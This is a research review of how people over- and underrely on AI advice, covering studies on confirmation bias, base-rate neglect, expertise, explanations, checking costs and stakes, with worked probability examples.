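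Confirmation bias can be hard to distinguish from sound reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer with an AI's help. This rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed the team's wrong answer and another disagreed. Confirmation bias may have contributed, but if the two AIs are equally accurate, their answers cancel out and the team has no reason to change its mind.

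Changes in a user's confidence are a better test. If an AI is right 75% of the time, its agreement should triple the odds a user gives their own answer, and its disagreement should divide those odds by 3. Under confirmation bias, agreement has the larger effect. Ambiguity aversion does not explain this difference, because the AI's accuracy is equally uncertain whether it agrees or disagrees.

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten and colleagues use the example of breast screening, where about 1% of women have cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so a woman who tests positive has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. If an AI with the same error rates flags a scan, someone who ignores the 1% will take the warning too seriously. If an AI that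 allows for the 1% says that a woman who tested positive is probably healthy, the same person may wrongly reject its advice.

Their experiment examined how base-rate neglect interacts with an AI's own bias. Participants read that in Europe colds are very common, influenza is common and dengue fever is very rare. They then diagnosed fictitious patients before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis, working through 60 patients with each of two AIs. Both AIs were right half the time, but one had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often.

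| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the skewed mistakes and lost confidence in the AI. But participants had also read that dengue was very rare, which was a sensible reason to reject a dengue diagnosis. The cases shown with the dengue-heavy AI included disproportionately many dengue patients, so people who applied the stated base rate properly would often have rejected correct advice and been counted as underrelying on the AI.

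Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but chose influenza about as often as a cold. This suggests that they neglected base rates only when comparing the two more common diseases. As they used the AI that often diagnosed dengue, their initial answers also shifted towards dengue. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the AI's bias amplified base-rate neglect. Alternatively, participants may have inferred from the AI's repeated diagnoses that dengue was common among these patients, and so learned a wrong base rate rather than ignoring the right one. In either case, the AI had already influenced their later initial answers, so counting only the answers they changed after seeing advice understates its influence.

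Researchers could separate base-rate neglect from ambiguity aversion by changing how common a disease is while keeping the statement about the AI's accuracy the same. Users who neglect base rates would respond to the advice the same way however common the disease was, while users who are only averse to ambiguity would take the change into account.

### When supervisors see only some of the mistakes

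People can also overrule a good machine because they lack the feedback to recognize that it is good, as de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their mathematical model, a supervisor decides whether to biopsy a patient, using their own view and a machine's recommendation. They find out whether the machine was right only if they do the biopsy. So they update their opinion of the machine after doing a biopsy against its advice, but not after overruling a recommendation to do one.

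Suppose the supervisor does not know whether the machine is good or poor. A good machine flags 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and a poor one flags 70% and 30%. The supervisor would follow a machine they knew to be good and overrule one they knew to be poor. The machine is in fact good, and the supervisor starts by following its advice. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease.

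The biopsies then find disease in 90 patients and nothing in another 90. Each confirmed case multiplies the odds that the machine is good by 9/7, but each false alarm divides them by 3, so the supervisor comes to doubt the machine. The machine also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but nobody checks them, so these correct results never count in its favour.

Once the supervisor relies on their own view, they do some biopsies that the machine advised against and see that it was often right. Their confidence in it recovers, they follow it again, and the doubts return. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this wavering never ends if few enough patients have the disease (at most about 33% with these numbers). If more than about 65% have it, the supervisor may become permanently convinced that a poor machine is good, because they never check the patients it wrongly cleared.

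ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, points out that persistent overruling therefore need not come from algorithm aversion. It need not come from ambiguity aversion either. Supervisors in the model overrule the machine because of their beliefs about its accuracy, whereas an ambiguity-averse supervisor might overrule a machine they believe is better than they are. Asking supervisors how accurate they think the machine is would help separate these explanations.

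The supervisor in the model does make a mistake, however, by ignoring how often the machine advises against a biopsy. When 10% of patients have the disease, a good machine gives this advice for 82% of all patients and a poor one for 66%, so the supervisor could learn from the frequency alone which kind they have.

### Designs that identify a cause

Experimenters can hold the advice fixed and change only its description. Herold and colleagues varied the supposed source, and Nguyen's trial varies the statement about accuracy. But a description can change several expectations at once. For example, the word "AI" may make people expect higher accuracy but also feel less certain about it.

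Experimenters can ask people how accurate they think the AI is, how accurate they think they are themselves, and how sure they are of both estimates. The answers show whether a mistaken belief about accuracy could explain what people do. Someone who rejects advice from an AI that they consider more accurate than themselves must have another reason.

Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, is one possible reason people reject AI advice. Researchers can measure it without an AI by asking people to choose between bets on urns with known and unknown odds. If ambiguity aversion causes the rejection, this measure should predict rejection mainly when the AI's accuracy is uncertain. If it predicts rejection just as well when people know the exact accuracy, the cause is more likely to be something that tends to accompany ambiguity aversion, such as general caution.

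Charging people for advice can reveal information bias only if they know the advice cannot improve their decision. Herold and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto in which people paid for predictions of plainly random outcomes after seeing a short run of correct predictions. This suggests they mistakenly believed the predictor had skill, because people who simply wanted information should have paid without first seeing correct predictions.

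### What existing studies can rule out

Experiments have ruled out more causes of underreliance than of overreliance. The forecasting experiment listed by INSEAD measured both beliefs about accuracy and attitudes to ambiguity, so it can rule out ambiguity aversion as the typical reaction among its participants. Herold and colleagues can rule out that people generally react more harshly to an AI's failures than to a person's, at least for stock predictions. But many experiments on AI advice measured neither beliefs nor attitudes. People in the hotel-review experiment rejected most of the AI's useful corrections, and ambiguity aversion, confirmation bias, overweighting of their own opinions and a low estimate of the AI's accuracy could each explain why.

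The alternative cause of overreliance that is hardest to rule out is that people overestimate the AI's accuracy. This could still explain the results of Hanaki and colleagues. The Toulouse experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation, but it did not involve AI. No experiment described so far shows that information bias makes people follow an AI's wrong advice when they know how accurate the AI is.

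## How does a user's knowledge change which error is likely?

The term "expert" is ambiguous in the common rule of thumb that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. It can mean someone who knows the subject, the AI system, or how good their own judgement is, and people often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, an experienced doctor may not know how often a diagnostic system errs, while an engineer who knows the system well may know no medicine. Both may overestimate how often they would be right without the system.

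These kinds of knowledge can also have opposite effects on reliance. A doctor who learns more medicine has less reason to follow an AI, because they are right more often on their own. But the same doctor has more reason to follow the AI after learning that it is highly accurate. A doctor who overrates their own judgement may reject good advice however much they know about medicine or AI.

### Knowledge of the subject

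*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) was an early comparison of experts and lay people, with 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They also estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European Union country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. They then all saw the same advice and could revise their estimates. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people.

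Members of the public gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight either way, less than people usually give to advice. Their forecasts with the algorithm's advice were less accurate than the public's, and Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice reduced their accuracy.

The evidence that experts become less accurate by discounting advice is weak. It comes from three events, and the advice gave only a 12% chance to the sanctions, which did happen. On the researchers' error scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, the advice averaged 0.68. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts discount advice than that doing so makes them less accurate. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. For example, 67 of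 the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the public group.

*AI, Take the Wheel* studied experienced players in trivia tournaments. Nine teams, with 23 players in total, answered each question, saw suggestions from two AI agents and then gave a final answer. The researchers describe strong teams as underrelying on the AI and weak teams as overrelying on it. But they name only one team of each kind, and they report that skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Middling teams best balanced the two errors. Even the weak teams were not novices, so the tournaments cannot show how novices behave.

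Across all teams, players failed to adopt a correct suggestion after 3.9% of their wrong first answers, and dropped 1.7% of their right first answers for a wrong suggestion. The players' confidence made a much larger difference to these rates:

| Team's confidence in its first answer | Underreliance | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 cases | 1.3% of 632 cases |
| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 cases | 8.8% of 34 cases |

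The 8.8% represents only three cases, so the rise in overreliance among unsure teams could be due to chance, but the fall in underreliance is much too large to be explained by chance. Players who knew a lot about trivia in general deferred to the AI almost every time they were unsure of a particular answer.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how experts combine an AI's prediction with their own judgment. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists looked at chest X-rays and estimated the probability of two kinds of abnormality. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

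The AI used only the X-ray, but it agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's estimates cut the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Radiologists became more accurate when they would otherwise have been unsure, but less accurate when they would have been confident that nothing was wrong. The estimates also improved accuracy when the AI rated an abnormality very unlikely, and reduced it when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

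Agarwal and colleagues find that two mistakes together explain this pattern best. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight and treated those estimates as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease (odds of 1 to 9), and a faint shadow on the X-ray triples those odds. A radiologist who notices the shadow should put the chance of disease at 25%. An AI that has detected the same shadow also gives 25%, so its estimate adds no new information. A radiologist who mistakes this estimate for separate evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50%. If they also give the AI too little weight, and multiply the odds by √3 instead of 3, they arrive at 37%. They believe they have discounted the AI's advice, but they would have been more accurate without it.

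This harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, and knowledge of medicine does not protect against that mistake. Agarwal and colleagues show that people whose only mistake is giving the AI's advice too little weight still benefit from it, though less than they could.

The radiologists seem to have missed how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, even though they had basic information about the AI. Before starting, they read how its accuracy compared with that of radiologists, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. They also read that the AI used only the X-ray.

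### Knowledge of the AI system

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) proposes that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn about it. In this theory, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little overestimate it, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. Horowitz and Kahn tested the theory with 9,000 adults in nine countries, using the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to military cadets.

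They measured three aspects of people's background in AI and combined them in an index. The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after seeing the AI's advice:

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (having programmed or used AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
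| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures include changes of answer whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. They show that people with a moderate background followed the AI more often, but not whether they followed it too often or whether people with the strongest background relied on it appropriately.

The fall at the upper end is less certain than it appears in the table. The coefficients behind the combined index put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but more than three quarters of respondents scored below 0.32. So for most respondents, the estimated chance of following the AI rose with their background in AI, although simple averages peak earlier, near the average score of about 0.22. The coefficients give 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest actual scores, just under 0.9, they give about 19%,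 almost the same as for people with no background. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

Other evidence on knowledge of AI shows a steady decline rather than the same curve. beSpacific's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It* describes research in the *Journal of Marketing* that found that the more people knew about AI, the less willing they were to use it. The researchers first saw this when they compared countries, and then ran six further studies with thousands of Americans. But willingness to use AI is different from reliance on its advice, since someone who rarely consults an AI may still follow its advice when they do.

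Experience of using AI may have the opposite effect. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, a study of event planning, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found that the more often people used generative AI, the more closely they followed its advice, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Frequent users were no more likely to ask for advice. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, however, people who said they knew what an algorithm was took less advice, whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from people.

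These studies variously measured quiz scores, habits and people's own claims to understand the technology. None measured whether people knew the accuracy of the particular system they were using, which they need to know to decide whether to follow its advice. Someone can understand how language models work without knowing whether a given model is good at questions about music.

The trivia players had to learn from experience how accurate their AI agents were. At first they knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The teams chose new AI partners as the tournaments went on, and their choices came to match the agents' performance fairly well. When a team's two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which the team picked the right one rose from 27% to 75%.

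Some of that improvement may have come from practice at the game, but knowledge of a particular system should produce this kind of change. Learning where an AI is good and where it is bad can reduce both errors, whereas learning only how good it is in general reduces one error but increases the other.

### Knowledge of one's own ability

Even a user who knows exactly how accurate an AI is must compare it with themselves, and people who overrate themselves should reject too much advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people who answered logic questions with four options, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers had been right, and the researchers compared the estimate with the true score:

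| | Underrated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overrated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and missed most of its useful corrections. He et al. conclude that overestimating one's own competence causes underreliance. But overraters also gave up right answers at least as often as people who estimated their score correctly, so they were not simply more stubborn.

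The way the researchers formed the groups also makes the cause hard to identify. Two people might each expect to get four questions right. One accepts the AI's good advice and gets four, while the other rejects it and gets two. Only the second person counts as having overrated themselves, although both had the same opinion of their ability. Rejecting good advice can therefore put someone in the overrating group, just as overrating themselves can lead someone to reject good advice.

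About half of the participants then worked through a tutorial that showed them the right answers to four more questions and explained their mistakes. Their estimates of their own scores became more accurate. Overraters tended to use the AI's advice better on the next six questions, though the improvement was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Underraters' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that underraters came to feel superior to the AI after learning that they were better than they had thought.

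Chance could explain part of both changes. People who do unexpectedly well or badly on six questions usually score closer to their usual level on the next six. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier results, not with similar people who had no tutorial, so they cannot say how much of the change the tutorial caused.

Colombatto and colleagues measured confidence before people saw any advice, which avoided the problem of defining groups by their results. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could request a plan from a generative AI. They did so 81% of the time. People who were confident in their own planning asked less often and, when they did, kept less closely to the AI's text. People who were confident in the AI did the reverse. This fits the finding that people prefer to bet on their own judgement in subjects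 they feel they know.

Perceived expertise helps people decide when to seek help only if it reflects real ability, and the study found little sign that it did. When people wrote plans without advice, their confidence had no clear relation to how complete the plans were. There were relatively few such plans, so the study could have missed a modest relation. But it offers no strong evidence that the people who turned down help were the ones who didn't need it.

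The same study shows how a user can benefit from advice and overrely on it at the same time. The researchers secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. People who asked for advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who did not. But only 15% of their plans included the removed step, compared with 30% of the plans written without advice. People chose whether to ask, so weaker planners may have asked more often. Those who asked may also have taken the AI's long, detailed answer as a sign that nothing was missing.

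Advice can also change what people think of their own ability. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues gave the AI's plan to a random subset of 300 people. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. If a user becomes more confident because the AI did much of the work, their confidence is a worse guide to how well they would do alone.

Using AI may remove the Dunning–Kruger effect, the pattern in many tasks where weak performers overrate their results and strong performers underrate them. RealKM (2025) reports two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The effect disappeared, and people who knew more about AI tended to overrate their own performance.

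Feedback on one's own ability has a modest effect on reliance. Before the aircraft survey, participants identified five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who did better followed the AI less, as they should have, but only by about one percentage point for each extra aircraft they identified correctly.

### Do novices overrely and experts underrely?

The rule of thumb is partly right about how often people follow advice. The national security professionals discounted advice more than the public did, and people who feel knowledgeable often take less of it. In the personal-finance experiment, for example, participants who felt knowledgeable accepted less and less of an AI's sound advice. But the rule also covers which error results, and that can't be inferred from how often people follow advice.

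Only someone who is wrong can underrely, so novices have many chances to do so. Only someone who is right can overrely, so experts have many chances to do that. The table gives these chances for 1,000 questions with two options, assuming that the user's mistakes are independent of the AI's:

| User's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Chances to underrely | Chances to overrely | Overreliance is the more common error if the user adopts the AI's answer in more than |
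|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 100 | 80% of disagreements |
| 90% | 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% of disagreements |
| 90% | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% of disagreements |

The last column assumes that the user cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose the novice and the expert in the first two rows both adopt the AI's answer in half of their disagreements. The novice makes 200 underreliance errors and 50 overreliance errors, while the expert makes 40 and 90. Although the two behave identically, their errors are the opposite of what the rule predicts. The rule would hold only if the novice followed the AI in more than 80% of disagreements and the expert in fewer than 31%.

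Most people follow AI advice far less often than the novice would have to. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted the AI's answer in only about a third of the disagreements in which the AI was right.

Novices can underrely on an algorithm even when they prefer it to a human adviser. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 671 people to make a visual estimate, then showed some of them another person's estimate and others an algorithm's estimate, which was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved 24% of the way towards the other person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They were right to give the algorithm more weight, but Logg and colleagues calculate that they should have adopted its estimate outright, because an estimate based on hundreds of people is usually much better than one person's guess. By that standard,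 they underrelied on the algorithm more than on the other person.

AI can also mislead experts, even on the kind of problem they know best. Trivia teams abandoned a correct first answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with it. Radiologists who would have been confident that an X-ray showed no abnormality became less accurate after seeing the AI's estimate.

The third row of the table shows why the rule may become more accurate for experts as AI improves. An expert who is right 90% of the time has more chances to overrely than to underrely on an AI that is right 80% of the time, but the reverse is true if the AI is right 95% of the time. If the expert keeps adopting the AI's answer in half of disagreements, the AI's improvement alone makes underreliance the more common error. An expert who learned to be wary of an older system may therefore be too wary of its replacement.

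Traits other than knowledge also affect how people use advice. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers separated facts about food from myths and could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. People who tend to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the verdict, spent less time on the explanation and reported relying more on the AI. A novice and an expert who both dislike making decisions might therefore use an AI in similar ways.

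Differences in skill within a profession may not predict who benefits from AI either. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their radiology data in which Yu and colleagues could not predict how much the AI would help or harm a radiologist from the radiologist's characteristics or unaided accuracy.

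## How does the task change which error is likely?

The same person can rely too much on an AI for one task and too little for another. They might paste an AI's wrong formula into a spreadsheet without testing it, then ignore its sound advice about a pension. Which error is likely depends partly on how difficult the task is, how hard the answer is to check, what is at stake, how soon the user learns the result, and whether there is a correct answer. Experiments on these features rarely measured information bias or ambiguity aversion, so most of what follows about those two biases is inference.

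### Difficulty

People usually take more advice on harder tasks. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and then revised their estimates. Labels attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people.

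In the first experiment, participants gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice about 0.17 more. The gap between these two increases was just under 0.04 in all three experiments. Earlier experiments had found either no such gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

The advice in the first two experiments was always the true number, so anyone who didn't fully adopt it was underrelying. Greater difficulty therefore reduced underreliance. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight when it came from the crowd and about 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm.

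Later research has paid more attention to overreliance. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise tend to overrely on AI as tasks become more complex. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) finds the same trend among simulated users, with overreliance rising from about 2% on the easiest tasks to 38% on the hardest when the AI was poor. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't show how real people behave.

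Even if people follow more wrong advice on hard tasks, underreliance can still be the more common error. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants got only 36% of hard law-school admission questions right before seeing a language model's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. The participant, the model or both were right in 62.1% of cases, so the model alone was right in about 26% and the participant alone in about 12%. Participants therefore had about twice as many chances to underrely as to overrely. If difficulty had reduced the model's accuracy more than the participants', the balance could have been reversed.

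Information bias should be more of a problem on easy tasks, because advice is worth nothing to someone who is already more accurate than the adviser. But people don't seem to ask for much less advice when a task is easier. In the Toulouse experiment with robot advisers, participants bought advice only slightly less often when the colour was easier to guess.

The effect of ambiguity aversion on hard tasks depends on whether the user's accuracy or the AI's becomes less certain. A user who has no idea how well they would do alone may prefer an AI with a known record on similar questions. If the AI's record comes only from easy questions, the same user may avoid it.

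### The cost of checking

A user can accept an AI's answer, check it, or do the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose between these options by weighing effort against reward. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a correct answer earns *B*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and checking always reveals the correct answer. Checking then adds

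(1 − *q*) × *B*

to the user's expected earnings. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. A user who skips a more expensive check will sometimes follow wrong advice, but has not necessarily made a mistake in deciding not to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants. People had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw an explanation, either a highlighted path through the maze or a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

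Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighted paths made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes, but reduced overreliance in hard ones, where following the path was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions were harder to check and did no better than no explanation. In one version, the path turned blue beyond the wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

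The studies counted any agreement with a wrong suggestion as overreliance, even if the person would have chosen the same exit alone. Mazes are also unusually easy to check, since people can see whether a path crosses a wall. A language model's explanation, by contrast, may be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how well people check a language model's answers. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, three relevant passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the averages in the study, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong:

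| Help with checking | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 60% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the types of error did. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, while passages led them to reject more right ones. In an exploratory analysis, the differences in acceptance were larger for lists and summaries than for simple facts such as a study's location.

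The explanations took the least time but did not help people catch mistakes. Besides saving effort, an explanation has to make a wrong answer look wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring this property, which it calls verifiability, separately from the answer's correctness. The participants' trust was understandable, though, because Irons and colleagues had told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had mostly prompted that AI to justify the answer.

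Other experiments with language models fit this pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants fact-checking claims could open two passages of evidence for each one, and 64% always opened both. Explanations did not increase overreliance in that experiment, perhaps because the evidence was easy to reach.

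*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in about 98,000 real chatbot conversations. Users questioned or disputed an answer in 29% of the replies that followed a checkable claim or recommendation. Among longer conversations, users did this often in 14% of those about technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing. Someone who runs a suggested command soon sees whether it works, which may explain part of the difference. But the chatbots may also have made more mistakes on technical questions, and the records don't show checks that users made elsewhere.

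Information bias should do less harm when advice is easy to check. A user who asks for unnecessary advice wastes some time, but can catch a wrong answer before acting on it. Explanations may also make users less inclined to seek more information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who received an explanation were less likely to ask a follow-up question, even though the answer might have been wrong.

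Easy checking should also weaken ambiguity aversion, because someone who can test an answer directly has less need to know how often the AI is right. When checking is hard or impossible, the AI's overall accuracy matters more, and not knowing it matters more too.

### Stakes and accountability

Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile. In another maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was higher.

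Serious consequences can also make people reject a better algorithm. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry out a service. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Each student saw one of six services. Three could have serious consequences: driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal cases. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

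Students chose the algorithm 51% of the time for the serious services and 71% of the time for the others. Success paid €4 for every service, and choosing the human expert lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Ambiguity aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the students knew both success rates and saw the playing cards that would determine the result. However, the serious consequences were imaginary, and the students could not check or correct the algorithm's work. Filiz and colleagues also note that earlier findings conflict on whether stakes affect algorithm aversion.

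The two experiments are compatible because higher stakes may encourage people to check an answer when they can and to turn to a human when they cannot.

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else, can have a different effect from high stakes. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 people to estimate the value of a house they were to imagine owning. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others had to report it on a loan application, where a lender might question it. Participants then saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent. Half learned that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000, and half learned nothing about accuracy. The table gives the average weight of advice for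 three of the four combinations:

| Decision and adviser | No accuracy figure | 90% accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, human agent | 0.58 | 0.79 |

For people deciding whether to sell, the 90% figure increased reliance on the human agent about as much as on the algorithm. For people filling in the loan application, it increased reliance only on the human agent. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who must justify a number value an algorithm's apparent objectivity, but that the figure also draws their attention to the algorithm's mistakes.

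Ambiguity aversion could explain why sellers relied more on the algorithm when they were given an accuracy figure, since the figure removes much of the ambiguity. But the sellers may have expected the algorithm to be less than 90% accurate. People filling in the loan application gave 0.72 of the weight to an algorithm of unknown accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accountability makes people avoid unknown odds. They felt only slightly more pressure to justify their decision than the sellers did (3.8 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale), so stronger accountability might have a different effect.

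The experiment also cannot show whether anyone relied too much or too little on the advice, because the advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate, whatever the house was worth.

Accountability gives people another reason to seek information that will not change their decision. A manager who has already chosen a supplier may ask an AI for its opinion so they can cite it later. The opinion may be useful as a defence, even though asking for it looks like information bias. People also check for the sake of others. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 52% said one reason they verified a chatbot's answers was to make sure of the information before passing it on.

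### Prompt feedback

Users can learn how accurate an AI is from feedback, but they need a lot of it. Someone who has checked 25 answers and found 20 correct can conclude only that the AI's accuracy is probably between about 61% and 91%. After 100 answers with 80 correct, the range is still about 71% to 87%. A programmer may collect that many results in a week, but someone choosing a mortgage may never collect them. If ambiguity aversion affects reliance, it should matter most for rare decisions and new users.

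Feedback can also mislead. In the model of biopsy decisions, a supervisor who sees only some of a machine's mistakes can lose confidence in a good machine. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback during the main part of their maze studies because seeing an algorithm fail can change people's trust in it. Their results therefore describe users whose opinion of the AI stays fairly stable, and the effort required to check the AI might have different effects when users see every mistake.

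Information bias may be harder than ambiguity to correct with feedback. Users can learn that an answer was right without learning that they would have got it right alone. In the stock-forecasting experiment, even detailed feedback did not stop people from overpaying.

### Questions without a correct answer

In the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, each photograph had a true number of people to aim for, but someone choosing between two careers has no such number. Ibrahim and colleagues note that weight of advice can still measure reliance when answers are not discrete, but it shows only how far the advice moved someone, not whether it should have.

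On a pure question of values, a person cannot overrely by following wrong advice or underrely by rejecting right advice. They can still overrely by letting an AI make a decision that should depend on their own priorities. Most questions about values also involve facts that an AI can get right or wrong, such as the length of a training course, so both errors remain possible for those parts.

Tasks with no correct answer may encourage information bias, because no result settles the matter and a user can always ask for one more argument. One way to detect the bias is to ask which reply from the AI would change the decision. If none would, further questions may reassure the user but cannot improve the choice.

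Ambiguity aversion can make people wary of the options themselves as well as of the AI. People rarely know how likely they are to be happy in a new city or job, and those who dislike unknown odds may reject advice to choose the less familiar option, however much they trust the AI.

### When one system does several tasks

People who use one AI for several tasks should judge it on each task separately, unless its performance on one is informative about another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether they do. Its 611 participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. A useful hint made one crop fairly easy to predict, but participants had to work out the other for themselves. For each prediction, they could use their own answer or delegate to an AI without seeing its answer.

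Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. Others had one that was just as good at one crop but made large or frequent mistakes on the other. Everyone saw the AI's record on each crop before deciding. The table shows how often people delegated the crop on which the AI was always good:

| Crop delegated | Mistakes on the other crop | AI good at both | AI poor at the other crop |
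|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, in half of rounds | 46% | 35% |
| Easy | Moderate, in every round | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Large, in half of rounds | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Moderate, in every round | 71% | 82% |

All the differences were significant except the one in the third row. When the AI made mistakes on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop less, although the AI's average error on the easy crop was only about a third of their own. Mistakes on one task thus caused underreliance on another. But moderate mistakes on the easy crop made people delegate the hard crop more, which increased appropriate reliance.

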